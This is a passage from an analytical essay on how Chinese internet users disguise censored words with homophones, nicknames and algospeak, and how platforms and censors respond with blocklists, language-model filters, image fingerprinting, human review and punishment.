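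In the two most heavily censored topics, between 63% and 97% of posts and comments used a substitute, depending on the type of user. Substitutes were much rarer in moderately censored topics. One of the two topics was an official whom users mocked for his expensive watch after an earthquake in Sichuan. Weibo deleted 82% of the posts the team collected about him, and users gave him names such as 无表哥, "brother no-watch". The other was a taxi driver who claimed to have met Xi. Weibo deleted 36% of the posts about him, and many users replaced his name with "Beijing taxi driver".

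The new wording also spread quickly. In both cases it was in use before Weibo started deleting posts. The taxi driver's name and its substitute were about equally common at first, but about ten hours after deletions began, the substitute surged and the name fell out of use. Surprisingly few users switched (only about 9% wrote both forms), and the change came mostly from newcomers who used the substitute from the start. They could often learn it from context. In the heavily censored topics, 44% of comments under a post with the original word used a substitute, compared with 10% in topics with little censorship.

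This supports the claim that a community can replace its vocabulary within hours without anyone organising it, but it is much weaker evidence that the replacement worked. Chen, Zhang and Wilson didn't measure whether posts with substitutes lasted longer. Most of their data is comments, and they never saw Weibo censor a comment for its politics, except by deleting the whole post above it. Many users may therefore have been disguising words that no filter would have blocked.

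Some substitutes probably had purposes other than evading censorship. "Brother no-watch" is a joke, and "Beijing taxi driver" is a normal way to describe somebody whose name you don't know. One uncensored topic also consisted mostly of new wording, a crude term for certain women. Users invented no substitutes for rumours about bird flu, although Weibo deleted 20% of those posts.

Missing data may exaggerate the pattern too. The team's software visited most users only once a day, so it missed posts that Weibo deleted quickly. If Weibo deleted posts with the original words sooner, the remaining sample would contain too many substitutes. The team argues that this matters little because comments make up most of the data. But deleting a post also removed its comments, so the comments could have the same bias.

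### Algospeak

Outside China, TikTok users also change their wording to get past the platform's algorithms, writing "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill". People call this "algospeak". In interviews in 2022, some creators described a race much like the one on Weibo. They believed TikTok's software had learned the older spellings, so they moved on to emojis, gestures or whispering.

It is hard to establish whether algospeak works. A researcher points out in the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) that TikTok publishes no statistics that would settle the question. Even when a disguised video stays online, an undisguised one might have stayed up too. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked far-right videos on TikTok and found that few disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit in the sound or text.

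The same problem affects evidence from Chinese video apps. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports coded terms in at least 11% of the potentially harmful teenage videos that its researchers found on Douyin and Kwai. This shows that disguised writing also helps people whom most readers would want a platform to stop. But the other videos, up to 89%, had also been online, and the researchers identified no coded terms in them.

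The largest study of Chinese algospeak, Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (2026), suggests that much of this wordplay responds to rumours about moderation. Zhao examined the captions of 200,913 videos in which Chinese creators retell the plots of films. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also had accounts on Douyin. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one altered word, even though Zhao looked only for Latin letters replacing Chinese characters, such as 精L for 精灵 (*jīnglíng*), "elf".

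Hardly any of the 2,067 altered terms were political. Most concerned subjects such as killing, death, the police and weapons. Creators also altered words like "first" and "most", apparently because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims, although a film summary isn't an advertisement. Zhao suspects that creators avoid the most sensitive political subjects altogether. If so, the wordplay is common where penalties are mild, and it is weak evidence of what happens where they are severe.

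Creators don't seem to know what the filters look for, either. Two commercial tools that check captions for risky words flagged only 61 of 171 real alterations in Zhao's sample, while creators had left thousands of other flagged words unchanged. A Douyin vice-president has called it a rumour that users must write 米 (*mǐ*), "rice", instead of "money". Douyin also says it can recognise altered words, which would often make the disguise both unnecessary and useless. The company has an interest in saying so, but Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than the moderation itself does.

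Weibo users' opinions are similarly hard to interpret. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, surveyed 526 people, mostly young women and students. Respondents considered satire, pinyin initials and homophones the most effective ways to avoid censorship, but 79% had been censored. The survey didn't test whether those methods worked better than others.

### How much disguise readers can follow

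A writer who changes more words may evade more filters but also lose more readers. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) model the writer as trying to maximize *U* × (1 − *D*), where *U* is the share of readers who understand a post and *D* is the probability that the filter detects it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of readers understand a light disguise and the filter catches it 80% of the time. The chance that a post gets past the filter and a given reader understands it is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. With a moderate disguise that 75% of readers understand and the filter catches 40% of the time, that chance rises to 45%. With a heavy disguise that only 15% understand and the filter catches 10% of the time, it falls to 13.5%. An unlimited supply of wordings is therefore not enough for users to stay ahead unless some fall in a middle range that readers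 still understand and the filter doesn't. Shared context widens that range by helping more readers understand, unless the filter has the same context.

Fillies and colleagues looked for this trade-off in seven language models, none newer than 2025. They wrote 20 English sentences of Covid-19 misinformation and disguised each in seven ways at five strengths, which made 700 versions. They tested whether each model could detect the misinformation and, separately, whether it could restore the altered words. As the disguise got heavier, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and the ability to restore the words fell in 33. Familiar tricks, such as replacing a letter with a number, had little effect on the models' performance.

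So disguise can still work against language models, at least the ones in this test. But the experiment had no human participants and used the models' ability to restore the original words as a stand-in for human understanding. It therefore can't show how much disguise makes a sentence unreadable to models while people still understand it, which is what matters most to this view. Models also sometimes flagged sentences whose original words they couldn't restore, so a filter can catch a disguised sentence without working out the pun.

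## The view that language models defeat wordplay because they read meaning

A keyword filter needs an entry for every spelling of a banned word, but a filter that interprets meaning needs only a list of the meanings the censor wants to block. If language models can interpret meaning reliably, they can treat all 841 near-homophones of a two-character word as the same word. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, predicts that, as a result, scandals that used to set off waves of public anger online will probably die out before they can spread.

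### Why meaning is harder to hide than a word

A pun has to leave readers enough clues to solve it, and a program can use many of the same clues. Readers solve "river crab" by noticing that the word doesn't fit, sounding it out, and finding a similar-sounding word that does, and a program can imitate each of these steps.

The forbidden meaning also rarely depends on a single word. Suppose someone posts that police beat a crowd of people who wanted their savings back from a bank in "the Netherlands". The false place name doesn't hide the police, the crowd or the savings. A model with a rule against posts about unrest could flag this post without knowing where the beating happened.

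The operator can also give a language model the post above a comment along with the comment itself, so that the model has the same clue to "crown prince" as a human reader.

Blocklists, by comparison, are large and inconsistent. *The effect of information controls on developers in China* (Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and Ruan, 2018) describes more than 1,000 Chinese blocklists, collected in 2016, that programmers had left in public GitHub projects. The lists contained over 200,000 different keywords and overlapped very little. One written rule, such as "flag calls to protest", could replace many of these entries, and any company could use it.

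### Working out who a nickname refers to

Programs used context to decode political nicknames well before today's language models. In 2012 some Weibo users called Bo Xilai, the fallen Communist Party chief of the south-western city of Chongqing, 平西王 (*Píngxī Wáng*), "Peace West King". This was the title of a 17th-century general who ruled the south-west. The nickname shares no characters with Bo's name.

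*Resolving Entity Morphs in Censored Data* (Huang et al., 2013) describes a program that finds the real names behind such nicknames. Given a nickname, the program gathered text from around the same dates, including text from outside Weibo, where people could write the real name, and treated the names it found as candidates. It then checked whether each candidate and the nickname looked alike, appeared alongside the same people, places and events, and were mentioned by socially connected users. If "Peace West King" and "Bo Xilai" both often appear with Chongqing and the same few officials, they are probably the same man. The program learned from solved examples how much each clue should count, and it beat simpler methods.

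A year later, several of the same researchers had programs invent nicknames instead. In *Be Appropriate and Funny*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014) took inspiration from nicknames people had coined, such as "instant noodles" for Zhou Yongkang, the former head of China's security apparatus. The last character of Zhou's name also appears in Master Kang, a popular noodle brand. People found the human nicknames funnier than the machine-made ones, but a decoding program also solved the human ones more easily.

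One likely reason is that people had already used the human nicknames in many posts, which gave the program more context. If so, wit makes a nickname easier to decode, because a funny nickname spreads faster and every post that repeats it adds context.

### Recovering a homophone step by step

A program can decode homophones by starting from their sound. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that restores disguised insults in Chinese posts to their normal spelling.

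The program first converts characters to pinyin without tones and links those that sound the same. A character with several readings gets links for each. The program also links sounds that speakers of various dialects mix up: *n* and *l*, *zh* and *z*, *ch* and *c*, *sh* and *s*, and *ng* and *n* at the end of a syllable.

Next, the program looks for candidates by comparing every short stretch of the post with a list of insults in their normal spelling. A stretch matches an insult if it is the same length and each of its characters links to the corresponding character in the insult. 辣鸡 (*làjī*, "spicy chicken") therefore matches 垃圾 (*lājī*, "rubbish"). Unfortunately, the everyday word 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") also matches 杠精 (*gàngjīng*), slang for somebody who argues about everything. To match by shape instead of sound, the program uses a table of lookalike characters and otherwise works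 the same way.

A language model then decides which matches fit the context. The model can assign a probability to a whole sentence by estimating how likely each token is, given the tokens before it, and multiplying the results. Call the sentence as written *X*, and the sentence with one word restored *X′*. The program calculates

log P(*X*) − log P(*X′*)

and restores the word if the result is negative, meaning that the restored sentence is more likely. Scoring the whole sentence matters because the words after a pun often give it away. When Ma and colleagues let the model use only the words before it, the results were clearly worse.

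In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "the moderators river-crabbed my post" a log probability of −42 and the version with "harmonised" −35. The difference of −7 means the restored sentence is about 1,100 times as likely (*e*⁷), so the program makes the change. For "we steamed a river crab for dinner", the two numbers might be −30 and −41, so the program keeps "river crab". If a post contains several possible disguises, the program restores the one with the largest difference first and then recalculates, because solving one pun can help with the next.

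Ma and colleagues tested this on two collections of Chinese posts, one of 4,586 and one of 10,415, in which software had replaced listed words with homophones. On the smaller and harder collection, sound matching alone found 93% of the disguised characters, but only 11% of the characters it flagged were disguised. Using the language model to check the matches reduced the share of disguised characters found to 69% but raised the share of correct flags to 91%.

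This largely answers the objection that a filter based on pinyin would catch every harmless phrase with the same sound. It also limits what a writer can gain from rare characters. When the team expanded the sound table from about 3,600 characters to nearly 21,000, the program's score for restoring whole sentences dropped by less than two points. Ma and colleagues point out that the list of insults changes over time but the sounds of Chinese characters hardly do.

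The score is F1, a standard measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of disguises a program finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For restoring whole sentences in the smaller collection, the program scored 70, while the best rival, a spelling corrector, scored 41. On the larger collection, the program scored 89 and the best rival scored 64. In a separate test on lookalike characters, it scored 95 and the spelling corrector scored 68.

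General-purpose models did badly without this help. When the team only asked two 2024 models to correct the disguised words in the smaller collection, GPT-4o scored 16 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 20. Inside the program, the best version with the newer Qwen3.5 scored 67, three points below the version with the older Baichuan2. Most of the gain seems to come from the sound table and the word list, which suggests that a general grasp of meaning wasn't enough, at least for these models.

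The test also favored the program, because the researchers disguised words from a list and then gave the program essentially the same words to look for. The program would have missed any disguised word that wasn't on its list, however well it matched sounds. It also doesn't handle split characters, emojis or puns between languages, so it would miss the rice bunny.

The method is not specific to insults, however, and a censor could fill the list with political names and events instead. Ma and colleagues evidently see this risk. They require users to get their authorisation, and they promise to refuse government agencies, but they have also posted the code publicly.

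### Training a model to ignore the disguise

A moderation system can reach the right verdict without restoring the original word. In *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the same verdict on a sentence with and without its disguise.

Wu and colleagues built a dataset called HED-COLD from 10,000 sentences about race, gender and region. The sentences came from COLD, an existing collection of Chinese posts labelled offensive or inoffensive. To find realistic substitutes for words, they used the suggestions of Google's Chinese typing software, which lets people enter a character by its sound or its structure. For example, 废物 (*fèiwù*, "good-for-nothing") could become 飞舞 (*fēiwǔ*, "to flutter"). They also rearranged the grammar of some sentences. A program then compared each new sentence with its original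 and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much. People checked a tenth of the remaining pairs and found that about 96% had kept both meaning and tone.

During training, a model received an original sentence and produced a verdict and an explanation of what the sentence meant. It then received the disguised version, and training adjusted it towards giving the same verdict and explanation. These pairs supply some of the information about sound and shape that tokens leave out. After enough examples, the model can connect a substitute's sound and shape with the meaning that fits the sentence.

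Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese language model, reached an F1 score of 0.876 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on 3,000 disguised test sentences, compared with 0.653 when it was trained only on ordinary COLD sentences.

Most of that big gain probably has little to do with homophones. The model's score on undisguised sentences also rose, from 0.679 to 0.848. Before the extra training, disguise had lowered its score by less than 0.03, so its main problem was recognising offensive language even when it was undisguised. BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model, started at 0.771 on the disguised sentences and improved only to 0.804.

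Wu and colleagues got better evidence from a second test on ToxiCloakCN, another team's dataset and the source of Ma and colleagues' smaller collection. The new training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on disguised sentences from 0.624 to 0.725, but its score on plain ones only from 0.693 to 0.701. Nearly all of the gain on disguised sentences must therefore come from handling disguise better, and these sentences were from outside the training set.

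All six models in this test scored slightly higher on disguised sentences than on plain ones. Disguising an insult shouldn't make it easier to recognise, so the models may have learned to treat a strange spelling as a sign of an insult. If so, they would probably also flag some of the many Chinese puns that don't disguise anything.

Models may not always need retraining to handle homophones. Guo, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Pronunciation* that adding pinyin to the prompt recovers much of the accuracy that models lose to homophones.

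### What Chinese censors have adopted

All of these were experiments by researchers, mostly on insults. The evidence about censors' own systems comes mainly from a leak, product descriptions and job advertisements, and it shows much more about how the systems are supposed to work than about how well they work.

The leak is the set of 133,000 items that Global Voices described. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it among about 300 gigabytes of data on an unsecured server, and China Media Project examined a small part. Each item it describes pairs an article, mostly from 2024, with the same instruction. The instruction is for a language model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. The categories include sport and culture, but the highest priority goes to military affairs, current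 politics and "social developments", which include emergencies and conflicts over people's livelihoods. The model returns its answer in a format that other software can process.

Apostol (2025), in *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, summarises an analysis of the data by the news site TechCrunch. According to TechCrunch, the system is meant to pick out political satire, including historical analogies about present-day politicians. "Peace West King" contains no banned word but would fit that description exactly.

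This design is very close to what the view predicts, because the operator describes a kind of meaning and leaves the model to recognise it in whatever words the writer chose. Global Voices quotes Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that a model trained on such instructions "would significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of information control.

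That is a prediction, though, and the published accounts of the leak include no error rates. China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's chatbot and got one of the categories back. But the articles the project describes were state media announcements and opinion pieces, which are much easier to sort than a six-word comment with a pun in it. Even among these, stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both "social developments" and "current politics".

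It's also unclear who made the dataset or what they used it for. China Media Project links the server to Baidu but couldn't confirm that the company was the source. The purpose stated in the instruction is monitoring public opinion, which could mean alerting officials to a growing scandal without deleting anything.

The December 2025 study by Ryan and colleagues is better evidence that censors use AI. They conclude that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Baidu, for example, sells a service, built on its own Ernie language models, that screens text, images, audio, video and live streams.

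Baidu's description of its review platform also shows where the company thinks its AI needs help. The AI first sorts posts into high-risk and standard queues. Human reviewers then handle satire, coded speech and anything that depends on context, and Baidu uses their decisions to train the models. If the view is right, language models should handle these cases well. A company selling AI moderation has reason to exaggerate what its software can do, so I find this division of labour more informative than the claims about speed.

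The job advertisements also suggest that censorship still depends on people. Employers in 2025 asked for "political acumen" and an eye for online trends, and expected managers to prepare for new memes and coded political speech. Ryan and colleagues think better technology will probably reduce this dependence. Language models have improved since then, so Baidu's division of labour may already be changing.

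### Known disguises and new ones

The main reply is that decoding a known disguise is much easier than noticing a new one. In the experiments, the researchers had always done part of the noticing beforehand. Huang's program received the nickname and had to find the person. Ma's had a list of words that might be disguised in a post. Wu's models were trained and tested on substitutes from the same typing software, although ToxiCloakCN shows that they learned more than those examples. Ma and colleagues say that their program restores variants of known terms and isn't meant to discover new slang. Wu and colleagues warn that fixed dictionaries and rules about similar sounds may miss some of the variety in real posts.

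The protests over the Henan banks show the difference. Once a censor adds "Henan" to the list of sensitive words, a program that links *n* and *l* can suggest that name whenever somebody mentions the Netherlands, and a language model can then judge whether the post is about Dutch banks or Chinese ones. But before the protests, censors had little reason to list the name of an entire province. Matching sounds doesn't help with "tulips" for bank deposits. A model could still work out the meaning from a long, angry post about frozen accounts, but probably not from a comment in which someone only asks when the tulips will bloom.

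A filter could instead flag words that seem out of place, without solving the pun. That would catch "river-crabbed", but also plenty of ordinary typing mistakes. A good disguise may not look odd, either. "Save the depositors of Dutch banks" looks like a normal sentence to anyone who hasn't been following the news from Henan.

The shortage of training examples that Law describes, which some scholars call the "authoritarian data problem", may also make new coinages hard to learn. Censors could import political posts from X or Facebook, but people write differently there than on Weibo, and Law cites simulations in which the extra data didn't make up for the shortage. Foreigners hired to write or label examples often don't understand the references.

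This argument works better against classifiers, which depend on labelled examples, than against language models, which can apply a written rule without them. A language model still can't have learned in training about something that happened last week. The operator can add recent news to the prompt, but a person or another program first has to work out which news people are joking about.

Even so, language models could greatly reduce the rest of the censor's work. When a reviewer spots a new nickname, one line in the prompt could cover its homophones, misspellings and many of its paraphrases, while a keyword filter might need hundreds of entries. The nickname would then work only until a reviewer noticed it. That can still be long enough. The nickname "Beijing taxi driver" came into wide use within hours, so a platform that needed a day to notice it would have missed much of the conversation.

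## The view that delay and punishment matter more than detection

A nickname may get past the filter for a day before a reviewer notices it, but the people who used it may still be punished. When Weibo announced its campaign against homophones in 2022, the China scholar Victor Mair predicted on Language Log that the authorities would never cope with the creativity of internet users. A commenter replied that catching people afterwards is easy. If you post something seditious under your own name and have to answer for it a week later, the commenter asked, have you "beaten the state because it took them a week to notice you"?

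Margaret Roberts, one of the three political scientists who built their own Chinese forum to study censorship, makes the fullest case for this view in *Censored* (2018). Roberts argues that censorship can be useful to a government even when people can get around it, because the government doesn't need to stop everyone. Censorship works like a tax, in that some information takes more time, money or effort to get, and most people won't bother.

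### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts describes three ways censors make people less likely to read or spread something. Fear means threatening to punish people for doing so. Friction means making the material harder to reach, for example by deleting posts, slowing down a website or moving a page down the search results. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people get distracted.

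Fear has drawbacks for a government. It works only if people know what is forbidden, and people resent being told what they can't share, as Roberts explained to Chen (2020) in *Molly Roberts on Censored*. Fear may also stop people from complaining about corrupt local officials, whom the central government would like to hear about. A state can credibly threaten journalists but not everyone with a phone. In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), Roberts said that the Chinese government therefore keeps fear mainly for influential people and uses friction and flooding on most of the public. People may not recognize friction as censorship, since they may blame their connection when a page won't load.

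On this account, friction works because most people have little interest in politics and plenty of other things to read. That makes it harder to say whether the censors or the punning writers are winning. Each new substitute for "harmony" got past the filter, but it also added friction for the writers' own readers. It lost some of them, and nobody could find the posts by searching for the original word.

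Delay matters because posts spread. Suppose 100 people have seen a post at first, and the total doubles every hour. After four hours 1,600 people have seen it, and after twelve hours about 410,000. A censor who deletes it after four hours has kept it from more than 99% of the people who would have seen it by the twelfth. Delay can also help the writer, since a disguise that keeps the post up for two more hours gives it four times as many readers. So detection still matters on this view, but its speed matters more than whether it catches everything.

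Some of Roberts's evidence comes from weekends, when censors delete posts more slowly, so news meets less friction. But the book is about what information people get, and Roberts told Chen that it can't show much about how censorship affects their opinions or actions. For that, Roberts pointed to other research, including a study that gave people a VPN, a tool for getting past China's national firewall, and later found an effect on their political views.

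### What censors deleted in 2011

If censors don't have to catch everything, they can choose which subjects to be strict about. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) inferred which subjects those were from the posts that disappeared. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese blogs and forums before censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly whether they were still up. They chose 85 topics in advance, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game, and collected posts on each by keyword. Including later rounds, they analysed 11,382,221 posts. Censors deleted about 13%, mostly within 24 hours.

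A topic's expected sensitivity was a poor guide to whether censors would delete posts about it. They deleted 24% of posts on the topics the team had rated most sensitive and 16% on those it had rated least sensitive. The timing of posts was more informative. The team found 87 surges in discussion, matched each to a real event, and sorted the events into five types: those with potential for collective action (such as protests), criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy, and other news. Two people who sorted the events independently agreed on 86 of the 87.

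For each surge, the team subtracted the usual share of posts deleted from the share deleted during the surge. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with potential for collective action, −1 for policy and −4 for other news. Censors were therefore no stricter than usual when people were arguing about power prices or the one-child policy.

Whether a post criticised or supported the government made little difference to whether censors deleted it. They deleted about 80% of both kinds during three collective action events, including Ai's arrest and protests in Inner Mongolia, and about 10% of both kinds on three policy topics. They left up a post calling the one-child policy brutal, but deleted one that condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou and praised the government's record on compensating people for demolished homes. They also cracked down on a false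 rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds out to buy salt.

These priorities would make many puns harmless to the censor, because a rude nickname for an official doesn't bring anyone onto the street. A call to gather might, but it has to tell strangers when and where to meet in words they understand, which leaves less room for disguise.

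King and colleagues also state that censorship by hand "cannot be evaded by clever phrasing". They didn't test this, and their data couldn't have shown it, because posts that disguised the keywords usually wouldn't have entered the sample. The study also left out Weibo and other short-post services, where much of the wordplay took place.

The bigger problem is that both studies predate most of Xi Jinping's time in power, including the team's later experiment, which found the same focus on collective action in 2013. Index on Censorship reports that for the last couple of years the regulator has also policed "gloomy emotions", a much broader target than collective action.

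### Listing nicknames and combinations

Censors' simplest response to a disguise was to add it to the blocklist. The best record of this is in leaked documents from Xiaohongshu, an app similar to Instagram. Xiaohongshu's moderators found 546 nicknames for Xi in two months, according to a China Digital Times article quoted in Language Log's *Typos as a means for circumventing censorship* (2022). VICE's *‘Adolf Xitler’ Among 500 Banned Nicknames for China’s President* gives the number as 564 and dates the search to 2020. It also reports that the moderators searched the internet for memes and blocked the names pre-emptively.

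The list includes at least ten variants of one crude nickname, each replacing Xi's surname, 习, with another character pronounced *xi*, such as 洗, "wash", or 喜, "delight in". A program that compared pinyin would have needed only one entry, so either Xiaohongshu had no such program or it didn't trust the results. The list also includes "Tsinghua graduate", a dig at Xi's university degree. Blocking that phrase would presumably have caught many people describing their own education. Hardly any of these names could start a protest, so the tolerance for criticism that King and colleagues found in 2011 evidently didn't extend to mocking Xi in 2020.

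Larger companies automated some of this work. In *II. Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson report that Baidu and Tencent, which owns WeChat, were checking for homophones by 2021, and they think this made homophones largely useless for evading censorship. The "Dutch banks" posts of the following summer suggest that homophones were still useful on Weibo.

Platforms also learned to block words only when they appear together. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) measured this on WeChat. WeChat checks messages on its own servers, so the researchers couldn't extract the blocklist from the app. Instead, they took 26,821 keywords they had found in other Chinese apps and sent them in batches to a group chat from accounts registered to Chinese phone numbers. When a batch didn't arrive, they kept halving it until they found what had triggered the block.

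They identified 174 blocked entries, of which 95 were fixed phrases and 79 combinations. More than half concerned the Tiananmen killings. One combination was "six-four", "student" and "democracy movement". WeChat delivered messages containing any one of these terms, but it blocked a message whose sender claimed to have a birthday on 4 June, to be a student, and to be reading a book about democracy movements.

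Keyword combinations let a censor target a subject without blocking the ordinary words used to discuss it. In August 2016, during protests in the city of Lianyungang over a rumoured nuclear plant, WeChat blocked messages that contained all four of these terms: the city's name, a nearby county's name, "city-wide strike", and a phrase giving a date. By November it had stopped blocking that combination. Combinations can also catch a partly disguised post if enough of the other words remain. But they fail more easily than single keywords, because every term must be present for a match.

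### Matching and reading pictures

Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) found that WeChat checked pictures in two ways. One program extracted text from each picture and looked for listed words. Another compared the picture with a list of banned pictures, and could recognise some altered copies. Neither analysed what a picture meant. In the tests, researchers posted images to Moments, WeChat's feed for friends, from an account registered abroad, and checked 60 seconds later whether a Chinese account could see them. WeChat typically took 5 to 30 seconds to remove a banned image.

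That is too slow for chat, where a message arrives almost at once. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) describes WeChat's solution. WeChat computes a fingerprint of each image file, a short code practically unique to that file, and compares it with stored fingerprints of banned files, which takes very little time. If there is no match, WeChat delivers the picture and queues it for the slower checks. If those find something forbidden, WeChat stores the fingerprint and blocks the file the next time anyone sends it.

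The researchers suspected that WeChat was using MD5, a common fingerprinting method with a known flaw that lets someone construct two different files with the same fingerprint. They made such a pair from their own logo and a picture of Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate who died in Chinese custody in 2017. After they sent the picture of Liu, WeChat blocked the logo as well, which confirmed their guess.

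This design also explained why the researchers had found less image filtering in group chats than on Moments in their 2017 work. The first attempt to send a file enabled the filter to recognise it, but they had sent many of the pictures only once, too few times to see the filter block them.

In a retest of 128 images from earlier studies, WeChat still blocked 111 in at least one part of the app. It blocked 109 in group chats and 109 on Moments, including 107 on both, but only 36 in chats between two people.

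The last number is probably the best technical evidence that detection isn't all that matters. WeChat could recognise the other 75 images, since it blocked them elsewhere, but it let them through in private conversations. It treated text the same way. Of the 26,821 keywords, WeChat blocked only the name of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, in two-person chats in June 2016, and none in August. Citizen Lab infers that the company considers private chats less risky, which makes sense if the aim is to stop content from spreading.

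### Adding human reviewers

In a 2024 interview reported by Batke and Edelson, a worker at a large search engine said that first-line reviewers each check more than 10,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves under three seconds per item, which is enough time to recognise a familiar pun but probably not to work out a new one. The worker still believed human review was necessary, because machines could handle only obvious content.

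Employers posted more than 1.7 million advertisements for censorship-related jobs between 2015 and 2022. The study that counted them found no evidence that better text or image analysis had much effect on hiring. Its data end just as chatbots were becoming popular, so they can't show whether language models have changed this.

### Making people answer for what they post

The authorities have to identify a writer before they can punish them. Rules from August 2014 required users of messaging apps to verify their identity before registering, and in 2017 the regulator strengthened real-name registration for forums and comments. Since 2016, regulations have explicitly allowed investigators to collect social media messages as evidence for legal proceedings. Citizen Lab mentions arrests over Moments posts for "insulting police".

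A pun offers little protection once everyone knows it, and the excuse that it was a joke works only if the police accept it. Around 2016, according to Citizen Lab, police detained an activist who had shared plans to wear a T-shirt bearing two nicknames for Xi, "Xi-tler" and "Steamed Bun Xi".

The 2017 rules also made people who run public accounts or moderate group chats liable for what appears there. This partly solves the censor's problem of interpreting context. A program may fail to identify why members of a group keep talking about tulips, but the person who runs the group probably knows and now has a reason to ask them to stop.

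Companies also report some users to the authorities. Batke and Edelson cite a 2021 study by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, which found that the choice of whom to report depended more on a writer's influence and the number of people reposting than on the topic. Officials can therefore learn of a popular pun before any software can detect its meaning. The finding also fits Roberts's claim that the state aims fear at people with an audience.

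The government also threatens platforms, and not only with fines. In April 2018 it ordered app stores to remove the country's four most popular news apps for weeks. A day later, authorities demanded the permanent closure of an account known for jokes and parody. The government doesn't give companies a complete blocklist. Batke and Edelson argue that withholding one helps the government, because companies could treat a complete list as permission to ignore everything else. Without one, a cautious company deletes whatever seems close to being forbidden. In 2020, the regulator hired a research institute to build a system that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and test how they responded.

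This liability helps explain why Chinese companies have spent so much on detecting homophones and reading pictures, which would otherwise count against the view that censors can tolerate an imperfect filter. Even if the government can accept some missed posts overall, it may punish a company severely for a single one. Companies also have a reason to censor less, because lively discussion keeps users on the site. Miller concluded from Weibo's internal chat logs and censored posts that platforms sometimes disobey the state's directives for commercial reasons.

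### Campaigns against wordplay

On 13 July 2022, Weibo announced a campaign against homophones, character variants and other "misspelled words" used "to spread harmful information". Innocent puns were still allowed in principle. Weibo also promised more inspections and incentives for writing standard characters. The video site Bilibili announced a similar crackdown that month.

Radio Free Asia's *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words* quotes the political analyst Wu Zuolai, who linked Weibo's notice to users' success in evading censorship during the Henan bank protests and Shanghai's lockdown. Xi would also soon seek a third term at a Party congress, and users were already calling him "narrow-necked bottle", 细颈瓶 (*xì jǐng píng*). Wu expected people to find other ways to communicate.

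On 11 October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Education began a national campaign against irregular language online. A Chinese newspaper commentary lists the official targets as distorting the "sound, shape and meaning" of words, making up jargon and bad memes, and overusing obscure expressions. These cover every tactic described in this history except putting text in pictures.

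The campaign's stated purpose went beyond politics, however. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued CAC Clear and Bright Special Campaign* (2024) lists protecting minors among the aims, and experts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* saw an attempt to curb young people's slang. The campaign concentrated on homepages, trending lists and recommendations, according to China Digital Times. Keeping a coded phrase off those pages is friction in Roberts's sense, because people can still write it but fewer will see it. Many Weibo users responded by blaming censors and platforms for such language.

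The newest rules take a different approach and apply to companies that manage content creators across several platforms. Five agencies issued them on 29 May 2026 (USITO, *CAC & Four Other Ministries Jointly Released Provisions*, 2026), and they took effect on 1 September. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules* (Zheng, 2026) lists four of the banned activities: fabricating topics to confuse the public, spreading fake or speculative information, "maliciously" rehashing negative information, and recycling old news to mislead people. *China imposes new rules on MCNs, platforms to curb online misconduct* (MLex, 2026) adds creating false personas and exploiting trending events.

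None of these accounts mentions homophones, codes or obscure wording. One of the seven activities that Zheng doesn't name could still cover them, but the rules may not need to. The regulator justified the bans by the posts' effects, such as stirring up public anger or social antagonism, and a coded post can have those effects as easily as a plain one.

### What the official totals can't show

Between 2021 and 2025, more than 60 special campaigns removed 828 million items of illegal or undesirable information and took action against 170 million accounts, according to Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration. He published these totals in the Party journal *Qiushi* in December 2026, and Cowhig's *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (2026) presents them in translation.

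These numbers don't measure how well the censors deal with disguised writing. They don't separate political posts from spam, fraud and pornography, or coded posts from plain ones, and they leave out the posts that censors missed and those they removed by mistake. "Action" against an account could mean anything from a warning to permanent closure. The total for items comes to only about 450,000 a day for the whole Chinese internet, while Weibo alone was carrying about 100 million posts a day a decade ago, so it presumably excludes routine deletions.

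The totals don't fit earlier official figures, either. At a press conference in 2022, the regulator reported that its 15 campaigns of 2021 had removed over 22 million items and dealt with 1.34 billion accounts, according to a digest of Chinese state media reports. That account figure is nearly eight times the one Zhuang gave for all five years. Perhaps the regulator changed what it counts, but until it explains the difference, the account totals are little use even for judging whether enforcement has become stricter.

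### When a ban spreads the joke

One objection is that banning a joke makes people want to hear it. Weibo's notice against homophones became a trending topic with over 180 million views, so it must have introduced some readers to puns they had never seen.

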